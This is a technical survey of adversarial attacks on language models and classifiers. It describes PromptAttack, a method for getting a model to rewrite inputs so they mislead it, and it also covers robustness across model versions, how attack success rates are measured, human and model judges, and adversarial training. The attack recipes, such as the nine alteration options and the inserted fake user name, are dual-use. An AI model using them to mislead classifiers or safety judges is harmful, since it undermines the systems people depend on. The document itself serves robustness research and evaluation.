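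Xilie Xu and colleagues designed their version of PromptAttack to make the victim model write examples that fool it, using only a few queries. The prompt has three parts. The first gives the original text and its correct label. The second asks for a new text with the same meaning that the model would label differently. The third tells the model how to alter the text and asks it to return only the new version. The tester then gives the new text to the same model with an ordinary classification instruction.

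The guidance on altering the text comes from a list of nine options:

| Level | Options |
|---|---|
| Character | Introduce typos in up to two words; change up to two letters; add up to two characters at the end |
| Word | Replace up to two words with synonyms; delete up to two unimportant words; add up to two neutral words |
| Sentence | Add a meaningless user name; paraphrase; change the sentence structure |

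In one published example, GPT-3.5 labelled a film review positive when it called the film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still "kind of heartwarming". GPT-3.5 then added the made-up user name "@kjdjq2" to the end of the review and labelled the new version negative. The user name has nothing to do with the film, so positive is still the correct label.

The filter for preserved meaning allows character-level and word-level changes to at most 15% of the words. Sentence-level changes have no such limit, because a paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Every new text must also reach a minimum BERTScore, a measure of similarity based on BERT's representations of the words. The minimum for each task is the average score of AdvGLUE's examples.

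For the main results, the tester tries all nine options and, if several succeed, keeps the one most similar to the original. One variant also shows the model five examples of the requested kind of change. The table gives the average attack success rate over six test sets, in per cent.

| Victim | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack, nine options | PromptAttack, nine options with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
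| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 37.58 | 9.77 | 50.82 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 40.76 | 10.36 | 63.20 | 61.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.51 | 6.64 | 42.54 | 48.34 |

The advantage over AdvGLUE depends on having nine attempts at each input. On GPT-3.5, no single option succeeded on more than 17% of inputs on average, even with examples, whereas AdvGLUE's texts, which were prepared in advance, succeeded on 25.51%. The figures therefore apply only to a tester who can check every attempt, as with the method from Yang's group, which produces 50 rewritings of each input.

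Some of the successes may also be chance. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 with its default settings, under which it can answer the same question differently each time. If it changed its answer by chance 3% of the time, about 24% of inputs would produce at least one wrong answer over nine attempts. The true rate is probably no higher than 3%, because the synonym option succeeded on only 3.23% of inputs. A tester could measure the effect by submitting each unaltered text nine times.

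The table alone cannot show which model is the most robust, because each model writes the adversarial examples used to attack it. A high success rate may mean that the model is easily misled or that it writes good adversarial examples. The smaller version of Llama 2, for example, often copied the arrows that separated the sample sentences in the request, and the filter rejected the results, which lowered the attack's success rate without making the model more robust.

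The results in *An LLM Can Fool Itself* suggest that a model can also be fooled by texts another model wrote. Texts written by GPT-3.5 misled the two Llama 2 models in 64.91% and 73.84% of cases, more often than those models' own texts did. The writing model's ability apparently mattered more than any match between it and the target. The results for texts written by the smaller Llama 2 model are less reliable, because the column for the larger one repeats the figures for its attack on itself in every task.

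### Whether updates make a model more robust

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023; revised March 2026) tested whether newer versions of chat models resist known attacks better than older ones. It covered ten versions of GPT, thirteen of Llama and ten of Alibaba's Qwen. The attacks were altered instructions from PromptBench and altered inputs from AdvGLUE, used separately and together.

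They found no consistent improvement. The three versions of GPT-3.5 differed greatly on SST-2, the collection of film-review sentences:

| GPT-3.5 version | Accuracy, original instruction | Accuracy, altered instruction |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% |

Yugeng Liu and colleagues inspected the November version's answers and found that it often ignored the required format. Misjudging the reviews cannot explain its 18.9% score, since guessing between two labels would give about 50%. They also limited answers in the classification tests to a single token, so any departure from the format hurts the score. Some of the Llama results have a similar problem, because Llama's tokenizer splits the label "not_entailment" into five tokens.

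GPT-4's results on MNLI, an inference dataset, show how a decline between model versions can look like a successful attack. With three worked examples in the prompt, the four versions scored 87.1%, 83.7%, 85.9% and 68.5% on unaltered material, and 87.7%, 82.7%, 85.0% and 65.2% with an altered instruction. The altered instruction lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points, while the last update lowered it by more than 17 points even on unaltered material. A tester who measured only accuracy under attack would blame the attack for a drop caused mostly by the update.

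The study therefore provides good evidence that an update can break a working application, but weaker evidence about whether newer versions are easier to mislead. The adversarial material came from attacks on other, mostly older models, so it would also miss any weakness introduced in a new version.

A model can change without any action by the user. In weekly tests in early 2024, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell on three datasets and rose on a fourth in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. Testers should record the exact version and repeat the tests after each change.

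Resistance to jailbreaking can improve while resistance to misclassification gets worse, or the reverse, because it depends on refusing a request rather than finding the right answer. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the worst of the three at classification but the best at refusing. The latest GPT-4o version that Liu's group tested, from November 2024, resisted jailbreaks better overall than its predecessors but was no better at classification. Neither result shows how well the models of 2026 resist attacks.

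To see whether safety training could cause such a trade-off, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 safety examples. The fine-tuned model refused far more harmful requests, but its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 83.8% to 52.2%. It also got worse at MNLI and at recognising duplicate questions. Its accuracy rose on two other datasets, but only from below 6% to about 17%, and the original model had evidently failed to produce the labels at all on those datasets. Results from one model and one training set cannot establish a general rule, but they show that developers should retest models on ordinary tasks after safety training.

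### How recent models cope

ChatGPT, Llama 2 and the early versions of GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. More recent studies have tested stronger models, usually by making the same kinds of random or rule-based changes to every model's prompts instead of searching for the most harmful change. These studies show how well models handle careless users and untidy text, which is an easier test than a deliberate attack.

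*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes included typos, extra spaces and missing function words. Padding put spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the question, and added context included personas and emotional phrases. A language model judged samples of the altered questions, and people checked the riskiest kinds. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost to the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

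| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Padding lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 much less than those of the Llama models, but word-level changes lowered their scores about as much as the Llama models' scores. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, so a typical change does less damage. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, by about two points.

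As in the tests of dialogue trackers, average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to their wording. If a model answers question *i* correctly in a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of its versions, the two parts are

$$V_{\text{question}} = \operatorname{Var}(p_i), \qquad V_{\text{wording}} = \operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1 - p_i)\big]$$

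Suppose a test has two questions, each worded in several ways. A model always gets the first right and gets the second right in half of its wordings. Its accuracy is 75%. Differences between questions contribute 0.0625 to the variance and differences in wording contribute 0.125, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the total. In the actual tests, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have changed even with the same wording.

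Chain of thought, or reasoning step by step before answering, might help a model notice and correct such noise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which chain of thought made models more robust, although they remained vulnerable. In *Brittlebench* it helped only slightly. With the most harmful word-level changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

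Reasoning made the losses larger in another experiment. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into 10% of the words in four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and school mathematics. They either replaced a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters.

| Model | Original text | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
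|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 points with it off. The GPT models answered only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between these losses is close to what chance could produce. The result is stronger evidence that reasoning doesn't remove the problem than that reasoning makes it worse.

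Some of the altered questions also had a different correct answer. For example, swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, and no reader could tell from the altered question that the number had been 15. A model that correctly solves the problem with 51 has not been misled, but the test counts its answer as wrong. In the mathematics problems, open models that had originally answered correctly went wrong 77% of the time when an error changed a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Testers should protect numbers from such changes, as Dong's group protected the requested values.

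The study also tested an explanation from *PromptRobust*, which reported that altered instructions seemed to shift the model's attention away from the words that mattered, for instance from "awful" in a review to a misspelled word in the instruction. Attention here means the weights that determine how much a model draws on each word when it processes the others. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues gave open models the misspelled text but imposed the attention weights from the correct text. If misdirected attention were the whole problem, accuracy should have recovered, but it fell further in three of the four models.

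Restoring the correct words while leaving the attention weights disturbed clearly recovered accuracy in only one model. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Misspellings thus seem to damage both the content of the words and the model's attention to them. Correcting the attention alone makes the model concentrate on the wrong content. The test used 100 mathematics problems, so the percentages are rough.

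Correcting the text before the model answers does not reliably help either. On a reading test, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama 3.1 lost to typos from hitting the wrong key, but it lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped. When the model corrected the text itself, its accuracy on the same test fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote passages that the questions depended on.

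Results also vary between models of similar ability. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what short programs do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original tasks, but on perturbed versions GPT-5.2 did much worse while Gemini 3 Pro stayed close to its original score. *LANTERN* (2026) found that, for small open models, the same kind of change could lower accuracy on one benchmark and raise it on another. A developer therefore cannot infer a model's robustness from its general ability or from its result on a different task.

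A search of research preprints found no comparable measurements for models newer than GPT-5.4. There is little evidence on how recent general models handle changes chosen to mislead them. The small losses in *Brittlebench* may understate the risk from such changes, since the commercial model in *FlipJev* withstood a neutral note but not phrases chosen to mislead it.

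## Judging whether an attack result is sound

An attack's success rate depends on the victim model, but also on how the tester counts errors, how many attempts each input gets and whether the altered inputs still have the same correct answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions from comparing success rates are unsupported, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly. Its running example is jailbreaking, but tests of classifiers have the same problems.

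### Which inputs the rate counts

Yang and colleagues' PAT preprint gives only percentages for the attack on BERT with MR reviews, but the counts can be calculated from them. BERT classified 179 of the 200 sampled reviews correctly, and the attack changed 77 of those answers, leaving 102 correct. Another published figure supports the count of 77. TextFooler failed on 50.65% of the reviews where PAT succeeded, which is 39 out of 77.

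The counts also show why accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate:

$$\frac{102}{200} = \frac{179}{200}\left(1 - \frac{77}{179}\right) = 51.0\%$$

If a paper's three figures don't fit this relation, rounding aside, its authors probably counted different inputs for different figures.

Other ways of counting give quite different rates for the same experiment. The table assumes that the 21 reviews BERT got wrong at the start stay wrong, which makes 98 errors after the attack.

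| Errors counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 77 new errors | 179 reviews classified correctly before | 43.0% |
| 77 new errors | All 200 reviews | 38.5% |
| All 98 errors | 179 reviews classified correctly before | 54.7% |
| All 98 errors | All 200 reviews | 49.0% |

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the AdvGLUE collection. Its formula for the success rate matches the third row if taken literally, although this may just be loose notation. Xilie Xu and colleagues explicitly restrict both counts to inputs the model got right before the attack.

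The success rate also doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 60% and the same 43% success rate would be right on only 34% of inputs under attack.

### Sampling error

A different sample of reviews would have given a somewhat different rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* inputs, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

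With *p* = 0.430 and *n* = 179, the margin of error is 7.3 percentage points, giving an interval of about 36% to 50%. Two attacks measured on separate samples of this size would need to differ by about 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. To reduce the margin to two points, the tester would need about 2,350 correctly classified inputs.

Two attacks can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same inputs, because the tester can ignore the inputs on which both succeed or both fail. TextFooler's success rate of 48.35% corresponds to about 88 reviews. PAT also succeeded on 38 of these, so TextFooler alone succeeded on about 50 reviews and PAT alone on 39. If the two attacks were equally strong, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly 30% of the time. TextFooler's five-point lead on MR is therefore weak evidence that the restricted version Yang's group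 used was stronger than PAT.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work warning that small evaluations produce wide intervals and unreliable comparisons, and extends the analysis to rare failures. Finding no failures in a small sample proves little about rare ones. If a model makes an error on 1.5% of inputs, a tester who tries 200 inputs has about a 5% chance of seeing no errors.

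These intervals account only for variation from the choice of inputs. Results can also differ on the same inputs if the attack masks words at random or the chat model varies its answers, so the tester should repeat the whole run.

### The number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

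If an attack makes 50 independent attempts on each input, each with a 1% chance of success, it succeeds on 39.5% of inputs. PAT's 43% could therefore come from rewritings that each have only about a 1.1% chance of success. It could also come from 77 reviews on which every rewriting works and 102 on which none does. The published rate fits both cases, but an attacker with one attempt would succeed about 1.1% of the time in the first case and 43% in the second.

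Real attempts fall between these extremes. When GPT-3.5 rewrote SST-2 reviews to fool itself, each of the nine instructions, used alone and without sample sentences, succeeded on between 1.38% and 22.36% of reviews. For 56.00% of reviews, at least one of the nine succeeded. That figure would have been 68% if the attempts had been independent, so evidently some reviews were easy to attack in several ways, while none of the instructions worked on others.

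A tester can show how the success rate changes with the number of attempts by reporting it after one attempt, after ten and after all of them. This takes little extra work because the tester already has the result of each attempt.

### Whether the correct answer changed

Changing a text without changing its meaning usually leaves its correct label the same, but not always. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

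More often, the attack changes the meaning of the text. In one TextFooler example from the paper, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" becomes a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switches from positive to negative, and a reader might well agree with the new label.

Boxin Wang and colleagues checked adversarial examples on a large scale when they built AdvGLUE. They recruited workers online and kept those who answered at least 85% of a set of training examples correctly. Five workers then labelled each altered text, which passed if at least four of them gave it the original label.

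The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people as well as models. Before any worker saw the texts, automatic filters removed examples that failed to mislead other models, changed more than 15% of the words or, for sentence-level attacks, were not similar enough to the original. The table gives each reason for rejection as a percentage of all examples from the word-level attacks.

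| | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mislead the other models | 61.5% | 41.4% |
| Changed too many words | 16.0% | 39.4% |
| Fewer than four workers agreed | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Accepted | 10.4% | 5.6% |

An example that misleads only one model may still be valid, so the first row does not measure whether meaning was preserved. Workers rejected about 53% of the texts that reached them on SST-2 and 71% on MNLI. These shares are still high, but the test was strict enough to reject unaltered texts as well. A qualified worker was right 80.4% of the time on original MNLI pairs. If five such workers made independent errors, about a quarter of the original MNLI pairs would also fail, compared with about 9% of the original SST-2 texts.

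Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered versions together and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They asked this rather than whether the sentences were similar because people may call two sentences similar just for sharing most of their words. Examples from two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' minimum of 4 ("agree").

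The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits until people on average agreed that the altered text kept its meaning. Substitutes had to be much closer to the original word, the whole sentence had to stay much more similar, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. On MR, the average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, while the success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. When they dropped only the limit on word similarity, the success rate rose to 52.9%.

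Strict limits discard good rewritings along with bad ones, so 10.6% probably understates how often a valid synonym attack could succeed. The true rate is between the two figures, and only a human check of the successful examples can narrow the range.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a survey of 378 people, the largest human study of such attacks discussed here. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, labelled the sentiment of each and judged whether a computer had altered it. The altered reviews came from nine word-level attacks, and no participant saw both versions of a review at this stage.

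| | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

The researchers stress that participants gave 28% of altered texts a different label from the original. But participants also relabelled 11% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. The study sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, whereas an attack in normal use might produce mostly small changes. No text was longer than 50 words.

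Like PAT, BERT-Attack, CLARE and BAE take their replacements from a masked language model. People suspected BAE's texts less often than those of most other attacks, but labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. Fluent replacements evidently don't guarantee a valid example, which makes the lack of human ratings for PAT more serious.

Later results vary widely. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a contest entry that combined several attacks, and human assessors found that only 11% of its examples preserved the meaning. By contrast, raters in *Q-FAKER* (2025) correctly labelled 84% of original texts and 82% of altered ones on a task about sensitive or toxic content. The attack's own developers ran that study, with only four raters. Still, the two results show that testers cannot assume a validity figure for one attack or task applies to another.

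Testers can run a small check of their own. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) describes one for reading tests, in which two people answer a question about each altered passage and a third settles disagreements. For sentiment, testers can mix altered and unaltered reviews and ask people to label them without seeing the originals. If people give the original label to 71% of the successful examples and 89% of the unaltered texts, roughly 80% of the successes are valid by comparison (0.71/0.89), and a reported success rate of 43% would fall to about 34%.

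### What perplexity misses

The perplexity of a text of *n* words, or tokens, is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Because the formula averages over the whole text, a bad word that a reader would notice may barely raise the perplexity of a long text. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 90 and an attack replaces a word of typical probability, one in 90, with a word of probability one in a million. Ignoring the effect on later words, perplexity rises from 90 to about 228 in a ten-word text but only to about 94 in a 200-word text.

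Perplexity also does not measure meaning. "It is the worst movie I have ever seen" is as fluent as the same sentence with "best", and a model that assigns similar probabilities to both words will give the sentences similar perplexities.

Grammar checkers can't replace human readers either. LanguageTool, a widely used checker, found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, while people who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

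The survey's other conclusion about grammar, that errors don't make a text seem less natural, may rest on reversed answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, but the paper appears to count "yes" as a report of an error. On that reading, BERT-Attack has the lowest share of texts containing errors (23.7%) but the highest share of texts to which it added errors (55.4%). CLARE shows the opposite pattern, with 53.8% and 16.4%. If "yes" meant that the grammar was correct, each attack's two figures are consistent, and texts with errors aroused more suspicion, as expected.

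### Language models as judges

Testers increasingly ask a large language model whether an altered text keeps its meaning and reads naturally. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o this way alongside human evaluators. On MR, the score meant to measure preserved meaning ranged from 60.61% to 66.20% across five attacks, and the fluency score from 28.41% to 38.03%. Such scores can rank attacks, but the ranking's reliability depends on how accurately the model judges the texts.

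The most encouraging evidence comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which compares a Gemini model's judgments with those of two people on 150 examples. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On whether two texts meant the same thing, the model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. The two people's kappa with each other was 0.634, so the model did about as well as a second person would have.

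A model judge can agree well with people on average and still be weak on borderline cases. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compares a model judge with five people on ordinary conversations. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 when all five people agreed, but 0.755 when only a plurality did. Altered texts whose meaning has arguably changed are probably more like the second group.

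An attack also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of rewritings that change the meaning. If an attack produces 50 such rewritings of one input and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. The tester should therefore compare the judge's decisions with people's, both on the examples the judge accepted from the attack and on a random sample of text.

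A similar problem has appeared in tests of whether chatbots give harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and finds that changes caused by the attacks reduced the judges' performance to near chance, which inflated the reported success rates. Judging harm differs from judging meaning, but in both tasks a judge that does well on ordinary text may do badly on text from an attack.

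### The case for automatic measures

Human checks are too expensive to use everywhere. Dyrmishi's nine attacks produced 25,283 successful examples. Each participant recruited through a paid platform received £3 and labelled five altered texts. At that price, a single opinion on every example would have cost about £15,000. A person also can't approve each candidate while an attack runs, since a search may try hundreds of candidates for one text.

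Automatic measures are also repeatable. Two laboratories that run the same version of GPT-2 on the same texts will get essentially the same perplexity, whereas human ratings depend on who takes part and how the question is worded, and even trained annotators disagree a good deal about altered texts. Repeatability makes automatic measures useful for comparing versions of one attack, where a constant bias matters less than random variation.

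Automatic measures of meaning need to be calibrated against human judgement. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier study in which such measures agreed poorly with human assessments of adversarial examples, and relies on two linguists for its own comparison. Morris and colleagues kept the human work small by having people set the limits and software apply them. A later tester would need to recheck those limits for a new attack, which may make different mistakes.

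### Controls

Any alteration to the input may cause some errors, so the tester needs to know how many the attack itself adds. This requires comparing a trigger with random phrases of the same length in the same place, and a steered rewriting with one made without the steering prompt.

This effect can be surprisingly large. Xilie Xu's group gave GPT-3.5 nine different instructions, and the most successful on SST-2 without sample sentences was a request for a meaningless user name, with a success rate of 22.36%. This isn't a perfect control, because the group also asked GPT-3.5 for a text that would be misclassified. But a 25% success rate for an inserted trigger would be much less impressive compared with this result.

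Competing attacks should run at full strength and under the same limits. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than had been reported for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler accepted less similar substitutes. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's limits, GeneticAttack succeeded on 95.0% of MR reviews and TextFooler on 91.1%. Under stricter limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap that could be due to chance with 1,000 reviews.

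TextFooler's apparent advantage in success rate over GeneticAttack came from looser limits on how it could change the text. But GeneticAttack's search needed more than 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler could still be the better choice for a tester who can make only a limited number of queries.

The tester should also choose settings, such as the wording of a trigger, on different inputs from those used for the final result. If the tester tries four equally good settings, each on a separate sample of 179 reviews, chance alone would make the best one look nearly four points better than it is. The bias is smaller when all four are tried on the same reviews, but it grows with the number of settings. PAT's main result on MR, which used the best of four trigger pairs, may include some of this bias.

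### What a report should state

At a minimum, a report of an attack result should state:

- the exact version of the victim model, the number of inputs sampled, the number it answered correctly beforehand and the number of those answers that changed, with an interval for the success rate;
- the number of attempts and queries per input, and the success rate of a single attempt;
- the changes the attack was free to make, and how often people gave the original label to a random sample of its successes and to unaltered texts;
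- the fluency of the original and altered texts, with the name of the model that scored them;
- the results of random or unsteered changes, and of competing attacks under the same limits;
- which data served to choose the settings and, for a test of a defence, whether the attacker knew about it.

It should also print a few successful examples picked at random, since examples chosen by the researchers tend to be the most convincing ones.

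## Using adversarial prompts to strengthen a model

A developer can improve a model by adding inputs that misled it to the training data, with their correct labels, and training the model again. This is called adversarial training. For example, BERT labelled the positive review "You watch for that sense of openness, of little surprises" as negative, so the developer would add this sentence to the training data with the label "positive".

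### The cost of generating examples

In its full form, adversarial training solves a min-max problem. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *A(x)* for the set of permitted alterations of a text *x* with the correct label *y*, the developer looks for

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x'),\, y\big)$$

The inner maximization finds the altered text on which the model does worst. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on that text.

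With images, the inner step takes fairly little compute because the gradient shows how to change every pixel slightly. With text, the developer has to search through combinations of replacement words, since a word can't be changed slightly. *PTP* (2023), which uses small perturbations to improve prompt tuning, notes that these searches are usually slow because there are many candidates and the model has to process each one.

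TextFooler queries the model an average of 1,134 times per IMDB review, so attacking each of the 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million runs of the model, compared with 25,000 for one pass of ordinary training.

The examples also go out of date as training changes the model's parameters. An old example may no longer cause an error, and other alterations may now cause one. Solving the min-max problem properly would require repeating the search throughout training. A common compromise is to generate examples once, often for only part of the data, and then retrain.

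### Training on prompts instead of examples

Yang and colleagues avoid the search by using only the first part of their own attack, PAT, for training. The developer blanks out some words and adds the misleading trigger, but doesn't fill in the blanks. For example, the review "It is the best movie I have ever seen" might become "It is a bad movie, It is the best [blank] I have ever seen".

The developer then runs both versions through the model that is being trained. For each, the model produces a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text and from which the classifier works out the label. Training pulls the two embeddings together. With *f(x)* for the embedding of the original text, *f(x<sub>p</sub>)* for that of the prompted version and *X* for the training set, the loss is the mean squared distance

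$$\mathcal{L}_p = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \lVert f(x_p) - f(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, (1.0, 0.2) for the review and (0.4, 0.6) for the prompted version. The squared distance between them would be 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If training halved the difference in each number, it would fall to 0.13.

On its own, this loss has a useless solution. The model could give every text the same embedding, which would bring the distance to zero but make classification impossible. Yang and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary classification loss *L<sub>o</sub>*:

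$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_o + (1 - \alpha) \mathcal{L}_p$$

They set α to 0.1 for MR and SNLI and to 0.2 for IMDB, so the embedding loss has a weight of 0.9 or 0.8. The two losses are on different scales, so these weights do not make robustness count nine or four times as much as accuracy. For example, at α = 0.1, the distance of 0.13 above and a classification loss of 1.2 would each contribute about 0.12 to the total.

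Since PAT produces its adversarial examples from such prompts, Yang and colleagues treat the prompt's embedding as a substitute for the finished example. Each training text needs one extra run of the model on its prompted version, so the computation should roughly double, whereas searching for adversarial examples multiplies it by hundreds. They say the method adds very little computation but do not report training times.

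The substitute is imperfect because a deployed model will receive complete sentences, without blanks or a trigger. The method works only if bringing a text closer to its prompted version also brings it closer to the rewritten versions an attacker might submit. It also trains the model to ignore an opening verdict that conflicts with the rest of the review, although such a verdict would make a human reader hesitate.

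In the journal version, Yang and colleagues describe the training as a lightweight minimax-style optimisation in which prompt texts take the place of adversarial examples. In the min-max formula above, prompted versions of a text would replace the altered texts in *A(x)*. The preprint's loss instead averages over random choices of which words to mask, with no inner maximum. Searching for the most harmful prompted version should make the training more demanding, and it still takes much less computation than searching for replacement words because the blanks stay empty.

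### Accuracy before and after training

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues compared BERT after ordinary training, after training with generated adversarial examples, and after their prompt-based training. They measured accuracy under attack on 200 test inputs per dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Ordinary | 89.60 | 46.5 | 51.0 |
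| MR | Generated examples | 88.00 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| MR | Prompts | 89.50 | 62.5 | 56.5 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 93.68 | 16.5 | 65.0 |
| IMDB | Generated examples | 91.00 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| IMDB | Prompts | 92.20 | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 86.77 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| SNLI | Generated examples | 82.53 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| SNLI | Prompts | 84.81 | 50.5 | 44.5 |

Prompt-based training raised accuracy under TextFooler by 16 points on MR, 50.5 on IMDB and 24.5 on SNLI, and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points on each. These gains are too large to be due to chance. The gain under PAT on MR is less certain, because it amounts to only 11 more correctly classified reviews.

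The especially large gain on IMDB fits the earlier observation that classifiers rely on only a few words of a long review. Blanking out random words during training should teach the model to use the rest of the review, which often repeats the same opinion. A ten-word sentence may have no other words that express the opinion.

Masking alone might account for much of the improvement. TextFooler adds no misleading sentence to a review, so a model may not need training on such sentences to resist it. Training on masked reviews without the trigger would show how much the trigger contributes, but the preprint does not include this comparison.

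Yang and colleagues used prompts for all of the training data but generated adversarial examples for only 25% of it, because generating them takes so long. This comparison is fair for a developer with limited computing time, but it does not show that prompts are better than a full set of adversarial examples. On IMDB, even the partial set provided most of the gain under TextFooler.

Accuracy under PAT also fell after training on generated examples, from 51.0% to 49.0% on MR and from 29.5% to 22.0% on SNLI. The MR drop amounts to only four reviews. For SNLI, the journal version gives 29.1% instead of 22.0%, which would mean almost no change. It is safer to conclude that these examples did not help against PAT than that they made the model weaker.

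The journal version reports smaller gains for prompt-based training on two of the datasets. Accuracy under TextFooler is 55.5% on MR and 43.9% on SNLI, down from 62.5% and 50.5% in the preprint, and the loss of clean accuracy on SNLI grows to 2.8 points. The journal version gives 71.3% for IMDB, but its figures for clean accuracy and attack success rate imply about 67%, which matches the preprint. The results for BERT with ordinary training are nearly identical in both versions, so the difference must come from the new form of training or from variation between training runs. The journal version's more elaborate method did not produce a clearly more robust model.

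### Whether resistance carries over to other attacks

A model trained against one attack may have learned to handle altered text in general, or only the kinds of alteration in its training data. Finding out which requires testing it with attacks that were not used in training. Readers can check this in the journal version, where Yang and colleagues tested the trained models with four attacks. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) under each attack after ordinary training and after prompt-based training.

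| | TextFooler | SemPSO | BERT-Attack | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 46.5 → 55.5 | 24.1 → 30.6 | 45.9 → 53.3 | 51.0 → 56.5 |
| IMDB | 16.5 → 71.3 | 7.0 → 50.3 | 18.3 → 51.0 | 65.7 → 80.5 |
| SNLI | 26.0 → 43.9 | 25.4 → 47.4 | 36.1 → 53.2 | 29.4 → 34.6 |

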